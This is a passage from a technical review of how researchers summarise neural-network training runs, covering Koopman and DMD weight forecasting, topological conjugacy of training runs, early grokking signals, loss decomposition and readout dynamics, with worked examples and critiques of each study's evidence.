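A = [ 0.725  −0.225 ; −0.225  0.725 ]

The eigenvalues are still 0.5 and 0.95. The modes are (1, 1), in which both weights shrink quickly together, and (1, −1), in which they shrink slowly from opposite sides of zero.

DMD can find only the patterns that the snapshots contain. In a run that starts at (1, 0), y stays at 0, so DMD cannot recover the 0.95. After 20 steps, x has shrunk to about a millionth, so a fit to later snapshots with any noise in them would find only the 0.95. The fitted eigenvalues would then change during the run even though the training rule stayed the same.

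The loss can serve as the observable instead. In this run it goes from 0.550 to 0.170 to 0.072, and no single multiplier fits, because it first falls to 31% of its value and then to 42%. But each value is an exact combination of the two before it:

L(t+2) = 1.1525·L(t+1) − 0.2256·L(t)

Including past values in this way, a technique called time delays, can recover patterns that a single measurement mixes together. The eigenvalues of this rule are 0.25 and 0.9025, the squares of 0.5 and 0.95, because the loss depends on x² and y². Eigenvalues from different observables therefore can't be compared directly.

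### A loss that defeats the linear rule

Now let the loss be w⁴/4 for a single weight w. The gradient is w³, so a step of gradient descent gives

w ← w − ηw³ = (1 − ηw²)·w

The multiplier depends on w and rises towards 1 as w shrinks. With η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, the weight falls to 0.9, 0.827, 0.771, 0.725 and 0.687 over five steps. DMD on these six snapshots gives a fixed multiplier of 0.924.

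| Step | True weight | DMD forecast from step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.654 | 0.634 |
| 15 | 0.486 | 0.311 |
| 100 | 0.216 | 0.0004 |

The linear model's forecast is accurate for one step but useless after a hundred, because the weight decays roughly as 1/√t, and an exponential cannot match that for long.

Extended DMD adds other functions of the weights to the snapshots. If w³ is included, the next value of w is exactly w − 0.1w³. But the next value of w³ depends on w⁵, w⁷ and w⁹, whose next values depend on even higher powers, so the list would have to go on forever. A better choice is 1/w², which rises by about 0.2 at every step. A linear rule that adds 0.2 per step from step 5 gives w = 0.218 at step 100, very close to the true value.

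Finding that function required knowing the loss, and nobody knows the loss of a real network in such a simple form. More data would not replace that knowledge. *Scaling Law of Neural Koopman Operators* (2026) shows that a finite set of observables and samples can't approximate the operator well for every function at once, so its error bounds apply to a chosen class of functions. The w⁴ loss also has an unusually low local learning coefficient, so a linear rule on the weights does worst near the flat minima that count as simple solutions.

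### Forecasting the weights

Dogra (2020), in *Dynamical Systems and Neural Networks*, proposed training a network normally for a while, fitting a linear rule to its weights, and replacing the remaining training steps with matrix multiplication. The idea was most attractive for networks that solve differential equations, because each evaluation of their loss requires derivatives of the outputs, which takes a lot of computation.

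The main obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has N² entries for a network with N weights. Dogra and Redman (2020), in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*, used a separate matrix for the weights entering each neuron. Their digit classifier has 16,750 weights and biases, so a single matrix would have about 281 million entries. They split the large first layer into even smaller groups, which brought the total to about 2.5 million. They assumed that the groups of weights evolve independently once training is near a minimum, where a nonlinear system often behaves like a linear one. By their estimate, a forecast step takes less computation than an ordinary training step only if each layer has fewer neurons than the batch has examples.

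The method was tested on the digit classifier and on a differential equation solver with 152 weights and biases, with 25 random starts for each setup.

| Network | Optimiser | Snapshots from | Length of forecast | Matched progress | Claimed speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solver | Adam | Steps 35,000–45,000 | 15,000 steps | 0.85 | 98× |
| Equation solver | Adagrad | Steps 35,000–45,000 | 15,000 steps | 1.00 | 132× |
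| Equation solver | Adadelta | Steps 35,000–45,000 | 15,000 steps | 1.00 | 141× |
| Digit classifier | Adadelta | Epochs 3–5 | 2 epochs | 0.97 | 15× |

Matched progress is the number of ordinary steps needed to reach the same loss as the forecast, divided by the number of forecast steps. The forecast lowered the loss in 84% of the Adam runs, 92% of the Adagrad runs and all the other runs. For the ten Adadelta solvers with the smallest errors, the typical error in a weight was 0.44% of the distance the weight travelled.

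These forecasts are accurate, but they cover an easy part of training. Dogra and Redman note that the Adadelta solver's weights were moving in nearly straight lines by then. They didn't compare their method with simply extending those lines, so it isn't clear how much the Koopman model added. The speed-ups also apply only to the forecast steps. The solver trained normally for 45,000 of its 60,000 steps, so forecasting the rest could cut the time for the whole run by at most a quarter.

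Tano, Portwood and Ragusa (2020), in *Accelerating training in artificial neural networks with dynamic mode decomposition*, made many short forecasts instead of one long one. Their network had 2.9 million weights and predicted the concentration of a pollutant at 2,670 points from six physical parameters. They fitted a DMD model to each layer's weights over 14 training steps, used it to jump 55 steps ahead, then resumed ordinary training and repeated the cycle. After 3,000 epochs, the error was about 100 times lower than without the jumps, on both training and test data. Training took 1.41 times as long, partly because the program had to copy the weights out of the network and back.

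The jumps added roughly 11,800 forecast steps to the 3,000 real ones, so an ordinary run with more steps or a higher learning rate would be a fairer comparison than one with the same number of epochs. When the forecasts exceeded a certain length, the error rose again, however many snapshots Tano and colleagues used. The jumps also helped less once the error was small.

Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020), in *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, fitted the same kind of model but didn't forecast weights. They trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits for 1,000 epochs and computed eigenvalues from the weights over the first 50, 100 and 500 epochs. The important eigenvalues were near 0 at first, and others appeared near 1 as the window grew. They took eigenvalues near 1 as a sign that training was approaching a fixed point and could stop.

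An eigenvalue near 1 means only that the weights have little systematic movement per step. In the w⁴ example, the multiplier is 0.995 at step 100, although the weight is still 0.216 away from the minimum. A random walk never settles, yet its eigenvalue is exactly 1 because its expected next position is its current one.

Manojlović and colleagues also used the modes to prune the network, which means setting some weights permanently to zero. They rebuilt the weights from the mode with eigenvalue 1 and the larger modes, then set to zero every weight that was close to zero in this reconstruction. This removed about 75% of the weights, and after further training the loss was no higher than the full network's. The part of the weights with eigenvalue 1 has stopped changing, so the procedure resembles removing the smallest weights. They compared it only with leaving the network unpruned. Later pruning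 methods developed the idea, and the review *Koopman operator theory* (2026) presents them as a way to identify dynamically inert weights.

### Larger networks and changing rules

DMD did much worse on standard image training. Turjeman, Berkov and colleagues (2022), in *The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training*, used it only to reconstruct a finished run, which is easier than forecasting. It worked for simple networks trained with plain gradient descent. It failed on a small convolutional network trained on randomly flipped and cropped CIFAR-10 images, where a model with 10 modes couldn't reproduce the run and one with 90 was unstable. It failed on ResNet18 even without the flipping and cropping.

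Turjeman and colleagues explain that using new versions of the images at every epoch changes the training map each time, so DMD has no fixed rule to find. A changing learning rate has the same effect. In the quadratic example, halving the learning rate changes the multipliers from 0.5 and 0.95 to 0.75 and 0.975. After 20 steps at the new rate, 60% of y remains, whereas a forecast made before the change would give 36%.

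They proposed grouping weights whose curves over training have nearly the same shape. Each group keeps one recorded curve w_r, and every other weight in it gets a scale and an offset:

w_i(t) ≈ a_i·w_r(t) + b_i

With twelve groups, the method reproduced the small network's training. For ResNet18, the reconstruction's test accuracy was highest with only two groups, which confine the path to a plane. This fits the evidence that useful paths lie in low-dimensional subspaces of weight space. But the method can't forecast a run, because it takes its reference curves from that same run.

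Weight forecasts still work well under controlled conditions. Hoover, James and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)*, retrained networks with only 17 or 27 weights on data that drifted over time, mostly in a cycle of 100 time steps. They fitted extended DMD to 300 sets of weights and forecast the next 100. The forecast networks had average accuracies between 98.1% and 100% on the six datasets.

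The observables included sine and cosine waves with the known period of the drift, so the model already contained the cycle. Reusing the weights from 100 steps earlier would be a natural baseline for the repeating datasets. Hoover and colleagues also had to train the three-class networks with a small amount of weight decay for the forecasts to work. Without it, the output weights kept growing, and the forecasts' accuracy was about 30%, roughly the level of guessing, instead of 100%.

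### When two runs are the same in different coordinates

Comparing runs requires less than forecasting them, because only the eigenvalues matter. Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, base the comparison on topological conjugacy. Two training maps T₁ and T₂ are conjugate if some continuous change of coordinates h, with a continuous inverse, satisfies

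h(T₁(w)) = T₂(h(w))

Two coordinate systems for the weights are conjugate when taking a training step and then converting the weights from one to the other gives the same result as converting them first and then taking a step. The coordinates (x, y) and (a, b) in the quadratic example are conjugate, and their matrices have the same eigenvalues. Reordering a network's neurons is also such a change of coordinates, so it doesn't change the eigenvalues. Comparing eigenvalues therefore avoids the problem that networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

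The method relies on a theorem that, as Redman and colleagues state it, says two systems that each converge to a stable fixed point are topologically conjugate exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues are the same. Equal eigenvalues correspond to a stricter equivalence, in which the map from one system to the other and its inverse are smooth as well as continuous. For example, suppose that x halves at every step and y shrinks to a quarter of its value. Let h(x) be x² for x ≥ 0 and −x² for x < 0. Since (0.5x)² = 0.25x², h turns the first system into the second, and both h and its inverse are continuous. The systems are therefore topologically conjugate, but DMD gives an eigenvalue of 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. They don't meet the stricter condition through h because its inverse is a square root, which isn't smooth at zero.

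Conjugate runs can also end at different weights. Suppose one run's weight approaches 3 and another's approaches −3, each covering half the remaining distance at every step. The change of coordinates h(w) = w − 6 makes the runs conjugate. Conjugacy compares only how the weights move, so the two networks may still compute quite different functions.

Runs with different amounts of noise can also have the same eigenvalues. Redman and colleagues interpret the eigenvalues of training with random batches as describing the average movement. For a random walk in a bowl with a pull of α = 0.1, the expected position, measured from the bottom, is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, whatever the size of the noise. So a run that settles at the bottom and a run that wanders far from it would have the same eigenvalue.

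They also assume that useful training isn't chaotic, because a finite set of modes can't represent chaotic motion. That may not hold at high learning rates, since Jiménez-González and colleagues found that tiny differences between runs grew exponentially at some of them.

### A check on a known equivalence

Redman and colleagues first tried the method on two optimisers that mathematicians already knew to be conjugate. Mirror descent updates a transformed version of each variable. In the version they used, for minimising a function f,

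1/x ← 1/x + η·f′(x)

The other optimiser is gradient descent on u = log x:

u ← u − η·x·f′(x)

For small steps, mirror descent and gradient descent both change x by about −ηx²·f′(x), so h is the exponential function. For f(x) = tan x, a learning rate of 0.01 and a start at x = 0.9, one step gives x = 0.8795 with mirror descent and 0.8793 with gradient descent.

Each optimiser ran for 100 steps from 25 starting points in two variables. The two descent methods' eigenvalues nearly coincided, and all were real and positive. The bisection method, which finds a zero by repeatedly halving an interval, gave complex eigenvalues. The two descent methods also matched on a sum of fourth powers, where the decay is not exponential, so DMD can give similar approximations for equivalent systems even when neither approximation is exact.

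The researchers measure how similar two systems are by the Wasserstein distance between their eigenvalues, which is the smallest total distance over all ways of pairing them. They then swap the members of randomly chosen pairs between the two sets and recompute the distance, 100 times. They treat it as evidence of a real difference if few of these shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original. The share that did was 25% for the two descent methods and 0% when either was compared with bisection.

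However, the original pairs are still available after the swaps, so a shuffled distance can never be larger than the original, and the share counts ties. Suppose one system has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.95, and the other has 0.7 and 0.97. Every shuffle ties with the original, so the share is 100%, even though after ten steps 0.1% of the pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 remains, compared with 2.8% of the pattern with eigenvalue 0.7. A high share is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equivalent.

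The distance is also hard to interpret. Eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their patterns take 69 and 693 steps to halve. Eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.2 are much further apart, but both patterns vanish almost at once.

### Width and early training

To fit each linear model of a network's training, Redman and colleagues needed several runs that stayed near the same path. They trained each network from its random starting weights and again from nine copies of those weights, each changed by about 0.1%, with the batches in the same order. They recorded only the weights into the output layer, added time delays and kept ten modes.

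Their first networks had one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 neurons and trained on handwritten digits for one epoch. The eigenvalues for 40 neurons were clearly separate from those for 5 and closer to those for 10. The shuffle test wasn't significant for either comparison, with shares of 55% and 81%. They conclude that going from 10 to 40 neurons improves the network by adding capacity rather than by changing how it trains.

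A control supports part of this, since the eigenvalues for 10 and 40 neurons were about as far apart as those of two 40-neuron networks with different seeds. But the difference at 5 neurons could also come from the number of time delays, which was 64 for the narrowest network and 8 for the widest to keep the data matrices the same size. With only ten modes and noisy training, changing the delays could by itself shift the fitted eigenvalues.

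The next experiment divided the first epoch of training into windows of 100 steps for two convolutional networks, LeNet on handwritten digits and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In both networks, the first window's eigenvalues differed most from those of the other windows, and the eigenvalues became similar across windows after about 700 steps. This agrees with an earlier study that used the loss and gradient size to locate transitions in training. Between steps 100 and 700, ResNet-20's eigenvalues changed more than LeNet's.

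Redman and colleagues describe these changes as transitions between classes of equivalent dynamics. But if the training rule stays the same, all the windows come from one system with one Koopman operator. The fitted eigenvalues can change just because the fast patterns have died out, as in the quadratic example. The windows may still help locate a stage of training, because they show when one set of movements replaces another.

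The comparison between the two networks gave the lowest shuffle shares, between 0% and 4% for the first four windows. Redman and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but the networks also trained on different images. Training both on the same dataset would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Transformers that grok and transformers that don't

The last experiment used one-layer transformers that learn modular addition. Redman and colleagues compared ordinary runs, which grok, with runs under Liu and colleagues' constraint of a small, fixed weight norm, which don't grok. They used 20 seeds for each and only the first 100 training steps, when the two groups had almost the same test loss. The output layer has more than 65,000 weights, so they reduced them to ten principal components before applying 32 time delays.

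The constrained runs had a complex pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle, which corresponds to a steady oscillation, while the ordinary runs had a pair outside it, which corresponds to a growing one. The constrained runs learn more slowly at first, so Redman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 steps from those runs, by which time their training loss was closer to that of the ordinary runs. The difference in eigenvalues remained. The researchers suggest that it may be possible to identify grokking before it happens.

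The experiment can't support that yet, because the constraint changes the training rule as well as the outcome. Weights with a fixed norm can't grow for long, so the constraint alone could keep the eigenvalues from falling outside the unit circle, whether or not the network would later grok. The theorem also doesn't cover the ordinary runs in this window, because it applies to systems approaching a stable fixed point, where no eigenvalue lies outside the circle. If a linear rule from the first 100 steps includes a growing pattern, it can't describe the whole run, because that growth can't continue indefinitely. An eigenvalue of 1.01 multiplies a pattern by 2.7 in 100 steps and by about 21,000 in 1,000 steps.

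A better test would compare runs that follow the same rule but grok at different times. Hu and colleagues' 40 runs of modular addition, some of which passed through detour states, converged at very different epochs. If eigenvalues from the first 100 steps could rank such runs by when they generalise, on seeds not used to choose the observables, that would be evidence of early warning.

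## Which changes during training can these summaries miss?

Each family of methods has its own sources of error. PCA produces waves from random walks, a hidden Markov model assumes steady measurements within a state, and a Koopman model assumes a linear rule. All of these methods also replace a checkpoint with a much shorter list of numbers, so they miss changes in the network that hardly affect those numbers.

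### Changes that move few outputs

Suppose we record a network's output on each of 1,000 probe inputs at 100 checkpoints. The outputs on 999 of the inputs rise from 0 to 1 after checkpoint 50. After checkpoint 75, the network learns a skill that matters only for the last input, and that output also rises from 0 to 1. Each of the 999 outputs has a variance of 0.25 and the last has a variance of 0.1875, so the last output accounts for 0.075% of the total variance. PC1 captures part of this because the last output is also higher in the second half of the run. PC2 captures the rest, which is 0.05% of the total.

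A plot of PC1 and PC2 would still show the skill, because nothing else happens in this run. PCA drops a small change only when changes with more total variance rank above it, and those can be small in each output if they affect many outputs. Suppose the 999 outputs also fluctuate at random by about 0.02, with one half going up whenever the other half goes down. This pattern has a variance of 999 × 0.0004, or about 0.4. That is about three times the skill's 0.125, so the pattern would replace the skill in PC2. With three such patterns, a four-component plot would miss the skill but still explain more than 99.9% of the variance.

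Dividing each output by its standard deviation barely helps, because one column in 1,000 then accounts for only 0.1% of the variance. Including 100 inputs that need the skill would raise PC2's share to about 5% in the original example, but the researcher would first have to suspect that the model was learning that skill.

InPCA can also miss changes that affect only a few images, because the Bhattacharyya distance it uses is averaged over images. With ten classes, if a model goes from uniform predictions to certain, correct ones on one image in 1,000, the distance increases by only about 0.001. By comparison, runs in Mao and colleagues' experiments that differed only in their seed were typically about 0.05 from their average.

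Plots of internal activations can hide a skill that matters as much as the others. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that classifies its inputs by two features, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It classifies unseen inputs perfectly by both. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explains over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one about 5%, so the top components separate the inputs only by the simple feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when there are four simple features alongside the nonlinear one, the nonlinear one is hard to find in a low-dimensional plot unless the points are already labeled.

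One cause is that networks favour the features they learn first. Training on the nonlinear feature beforehand narrowed the gap between it and the simple one. A skill that appears late in training may therefore be among the easiest to miss. However, these experiments examined trained networks rather than training paths. Each feature also had its own output, so PCA on the outputs would probably not have favoured the simple one.

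### Events that averages hide

Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps, and at each step the loss on a different one of 1,000 tokens falls by 1 while the loss on the others stays the same. The average loss then falls by 0.001 at every step, so its curve is a straight line even though the loss on every token fell abruptly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such events by splitting the loss in two ways, by token and by direction in weight space. Between two checkpoints, the loss on token x changes by about

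Σ_b (b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ)

Here each b is a direction, ∇L(x) is the token's gradient and Δθ is the change in the weights. Suppose the gradient is −2 along one direction and 1 along another, and the weights move by 0.1 and 0.15. These movements contribute −0.2 and +0.15 to the change in the token's loss, which falls by only 0.05 because the two larger contributions mostly cancel. The researchers also added a term for curvature, which made little difference.

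POLCA chooses directions by computing the Hessian at intervals during training and taking its steepest direction at right angles to those already chosen. Steep directions often reflect oscillation, as Song and colleagues found, so the method discards any direction along which the average loss rises over the run. For each remaining direction, it also discards the tokens whose loss rises, then groups the other tokens by the shape of their loss curves along that direction.

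The first test used a transformer with 9.5 million weights that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Some output digits need a 1 carried from the column to the right. The researchers checked whether any cluster consisted mainly of these digits, and whether clusters had breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
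|---|---|---|
| Each token's total loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by the 50 largest weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss split by POLCA's directions | 97% | 36% |

When digits are random, 45% of additions carry into the tens column and 49.5% into the hundreds, so 51% is about what a cluster would contain by chance. Splitting the loss therefore did reveal a skill that was hidden in the total loss. The 97% is somewhat inflated, though, because it comes from the best cluster across up to 50 directions, whereas the total loss allowed only one clustering. Random directions also reached 90%, which suggests that splitting the loss matters more for finding carries than the choice of directions.

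POLCA's directions made a clear difference only for late breakthroughs, and the paper defines a breakthrough loosely, as the step at which a curve's slope increases most. The definition sets no minimum size, so even a gentle bend late in training can count. For a falling loss, the paper's formula marks the point where the fall levels off, although the researchers describe it as the start of the fall.

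They then trained a 40-million-weight model on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 lowered the average loss, and 22 of these had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss dropped suddenly along one direction while its total loss fell smoothly. Along another direction, the loss on phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases, such as items in a list. The labels are weaker evidence than the carries because the researchers refined them by reading examples and reported no comparison with random groups of tokens.

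The weight metrics used in a hidden Markov model are totals over the whole network. If one layer's squared norm rises by 10 while another's falls by 10, the network's L2 norm doesn't change.

### Changes outside the probes and metrics

If no probe input repeats an earlier sequence, trajectory PCA can't show an induction head forming. The metrics in a hidden Markov model limit it in a similar way. Consider two weight matrices:

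P = [ 0 1 0 ; 0 0 1 ; 1 0 0 ], Q = [ 0 0 1 ; 1 0 0 ; 0 1 0 ]

The matrix P turns the signals (a, b, c) into (b, c, a), and the matrix Q turns them into (c, a, b). They cycle the signals in opposite directions, but all 14 of Hu and colleagues' metrics are equal for the two matrices. For example, both have a trace of 0 and singular values that are all 1. A network that learned P would therefore be assigned the same state as one that learned Q.

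Outputs can also lag behind what a network has learned. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the unembedding (or readout) matrix, which turns a language model's last hidden state into logits. Each token has a row in this matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row and the hidden state. A logit can change because the hidden state changed, the readout changed, or both did.

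For prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, the probe was nearly perfect by step 512, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. A PCA plot of the logits for those two words would have shown no skill, although the hidden state already contained the subject's number.

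No readout from any other intermediate checkpoint did better than chance on the step-512 states, so a slow readout isn't the whole explanation. Probes also need a baseline from before training. On a task about who receives an object, the probe was already 92.8% accurate on an untrained network.

He and colleagues tested the effect of the readout more directly by training four models with 31 million weights. Raising only the readout's learning rate from a quarter of the usual rate to four times it moved the median peak of the readout's features from step 128 to step 32. The four models' final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The timing of a turn in the outputs could therefore depend on how fast the readout learns. They trained each model only once. The readout also held 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

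A summary can also change while the network's predictions stay the same. If every scaling factor in the final normalisation layer doubles and every entry of the readout halves, the logits don't change. But the readout's norm falls by half, so a metric that covered the readout but not the normalisation layer would show a large change.

### Testing for a stage in the readout

He and colleagues also looked for a stage in the readout's development, using 32 checkpoints from each of four public language models (three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B). They fitted a sparse dictionary, which is a large set of directions called features. Each token's row uses only a few of these features. The same features cover all the checkpoints, so the researchers could follow each feature through training.

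They then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the features rotated and how much their sizes changed. The score for a window of training is the geometric mean of the six, which is high only when all six are large together. As a control, they shifted each series in time by a different random amount, moving values that ran off the end back to the beginning. This keeps the ups and downs of each series but breaks their alignment in time.

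| Model | Window with the highest score | p-value against shifted series | Resamples that gave the same window (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.005 | 370 |
| Pythia-1B | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.005 | 283 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.04 | 222 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Steps 9,000–28,000 | 0.12 | 399 |

This is a better test than most claims about stages receive. Of the 21 dictionaries fitted to the Pythia models, 20 gave the same window, though in Pythia-6.9B a third of the resamples gave steps 9,000–28,000 instead. The test fails on OLMo-2-7B. Nearly every resample there gives the same window, but the changes coincide no more than they often do in shifted series.

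The control tests only whether the six changes coincide, not the broader question of whether training has a stage there. All six come from the same dictionary, so one disturbance could move several of them at once. The Pythia window also contains only two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. Measures that don't use the dictionary show the largest movement slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512.

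The choice of checkpoints had an even larger effect on individual features. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, this share fell to 0.02%.

PCA would have shown little about how many separate changes there were, because a path through 32 checkpoints never needs more than 31 components, however many groups of tokens change along it. When He and colleagues ran PCA on the rows instead, 256 components shared by all the checkpoints explained 23% of the variance in Pythia-1B, compared with 86% for the dictionary.

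### One curve for massive activations

Massive activations are a few values inside a transformer that can be thousands of times larger than the typical value in their layer. They stay nearly constant across inputs and act like biases. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed the ratio of the largest activation to the median in all 188 layers of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion weights. They averaged it over ten texts. In the first and last few layers the ratio usually peaked early and then fell, while in the middle layers it kept rising. One equation describes both patterns:

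f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log x + K, where x = γt + t₀

Each layer has its own five constants, and the mean R² was 0.984. The lowest R² was 0.931, but one of the paper's tables lists it for the 14-million-weight model and another lists it for the 160-million-weight model.

A high R² is easier to reach on a smooth curve with few points, and some layers had only 27 checkpoints. A simpler curve with three constants also had a mean R² above 0.96 for six of the nine model sizes, though it fit the others poorly. The equation can't describe a second turn. When A and λ are positive, its slope changes sign exactly once, so it can show at most the two reported stages, a rise and a fall. For many middle layers, the equation's peak falls after the end of training, so it can't be checked.

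They also tried to predict the constants from the architecture alone. The best R² on held-out layers was 0.85 for K, the level the ratio eventually approaches, but only 0.056 for γ, which strongly affects when the peak comes. They therefore could not reliably predict the timing, although they claim moderate accuracy for it in the abstract. Even the result for K may not hold for a new architecture, because the 188 layers come from only nine similar models, and a random split probably puts layers of the same model in both the training and held-out sets.

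Two other studies of Pythia models found abrupt early changes that a simple formula or test failed to capture. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) fits a one-exponent law to each prediction's logits, sorted by size. In Pythia-410M, the fit has an R² of 0.99 before training and again by step 512, but 0.68 at step 64. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies a standard change-point test to an internal measure at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The test finds no significant change point, although the measure is between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and near zero from step 4,000 onwards. With so few checkpoints and such large swings, the lack of a significant result is weak evidence of gradual development.

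### Cost and scale

Researchers can study large models, train many runs or save closely spaced checkpoints, but they can rarely do all three. Analyses of weight paths have reached 70.4 million weights in *Mode Dynamics* (2026), which follows every weight of one Pythia model.

| Method | Study | Weights in the largest model | Runs | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA of outputs | Olsson and colleagues | 13 billion | Several, one per model | 15 for most large models |
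| PCA of outputs | Carroll and colleagues | 2.65 million | 24 | 2,203 |
| Modes of the weight path | *Mode Dynamics* | 70.4 million | 1 | 51 |
| InPCA | Mao and colleagues | 43.9 million | 2,296 | About 70 |
| Hidden Markov model | *PolyPythias* | 410 million | 10 per model size | Up to 154 |
| Koopman model | Redman and colleagues | Over 65,000 (output layer only) | 40 | 100 steps |
| Loss split by direction | Kangaslahti and colleagues | 40 million | 1 | 70 |
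| Sparse dictionary | He and colleagues | About 7 billion | 1 per model | 32 |
| Curve for massive activations | Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues | 12 billion | 1 per model | At least 27 |

Researchers have fitted Koopman models to larger networks, including one with 2.9 million weights (Tano and colleagues), but to only 14 training steps at a time. The studies of models with billions of weights include only one run per model, so they can't show whether runs with different random seeds develop differently.

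Closely spaced checkpoints take a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 12-billion-weight model takes 24 gigabytes, and the 154 public checkpoints from its training run take 3.7 terabytes. In their addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps according to the main text, or every 5 according to an appendix. Saving the 12-billion-weight model every 20 steps over a 143,000-step run would produce 7,150 checkpoints, or about 172 terabytes. For larger models, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest directions that take less computation than the Hessian's, but warn that sparser checkpoints would leave less signal.

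Most researchers depend on the checkpoints that developers publish, and these often start too late to show early changes. According to the survey by He and colleagues, TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart, and Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000. A reorganisation as early and short as the one in the Pythia readouts would fall between these checkpoints.
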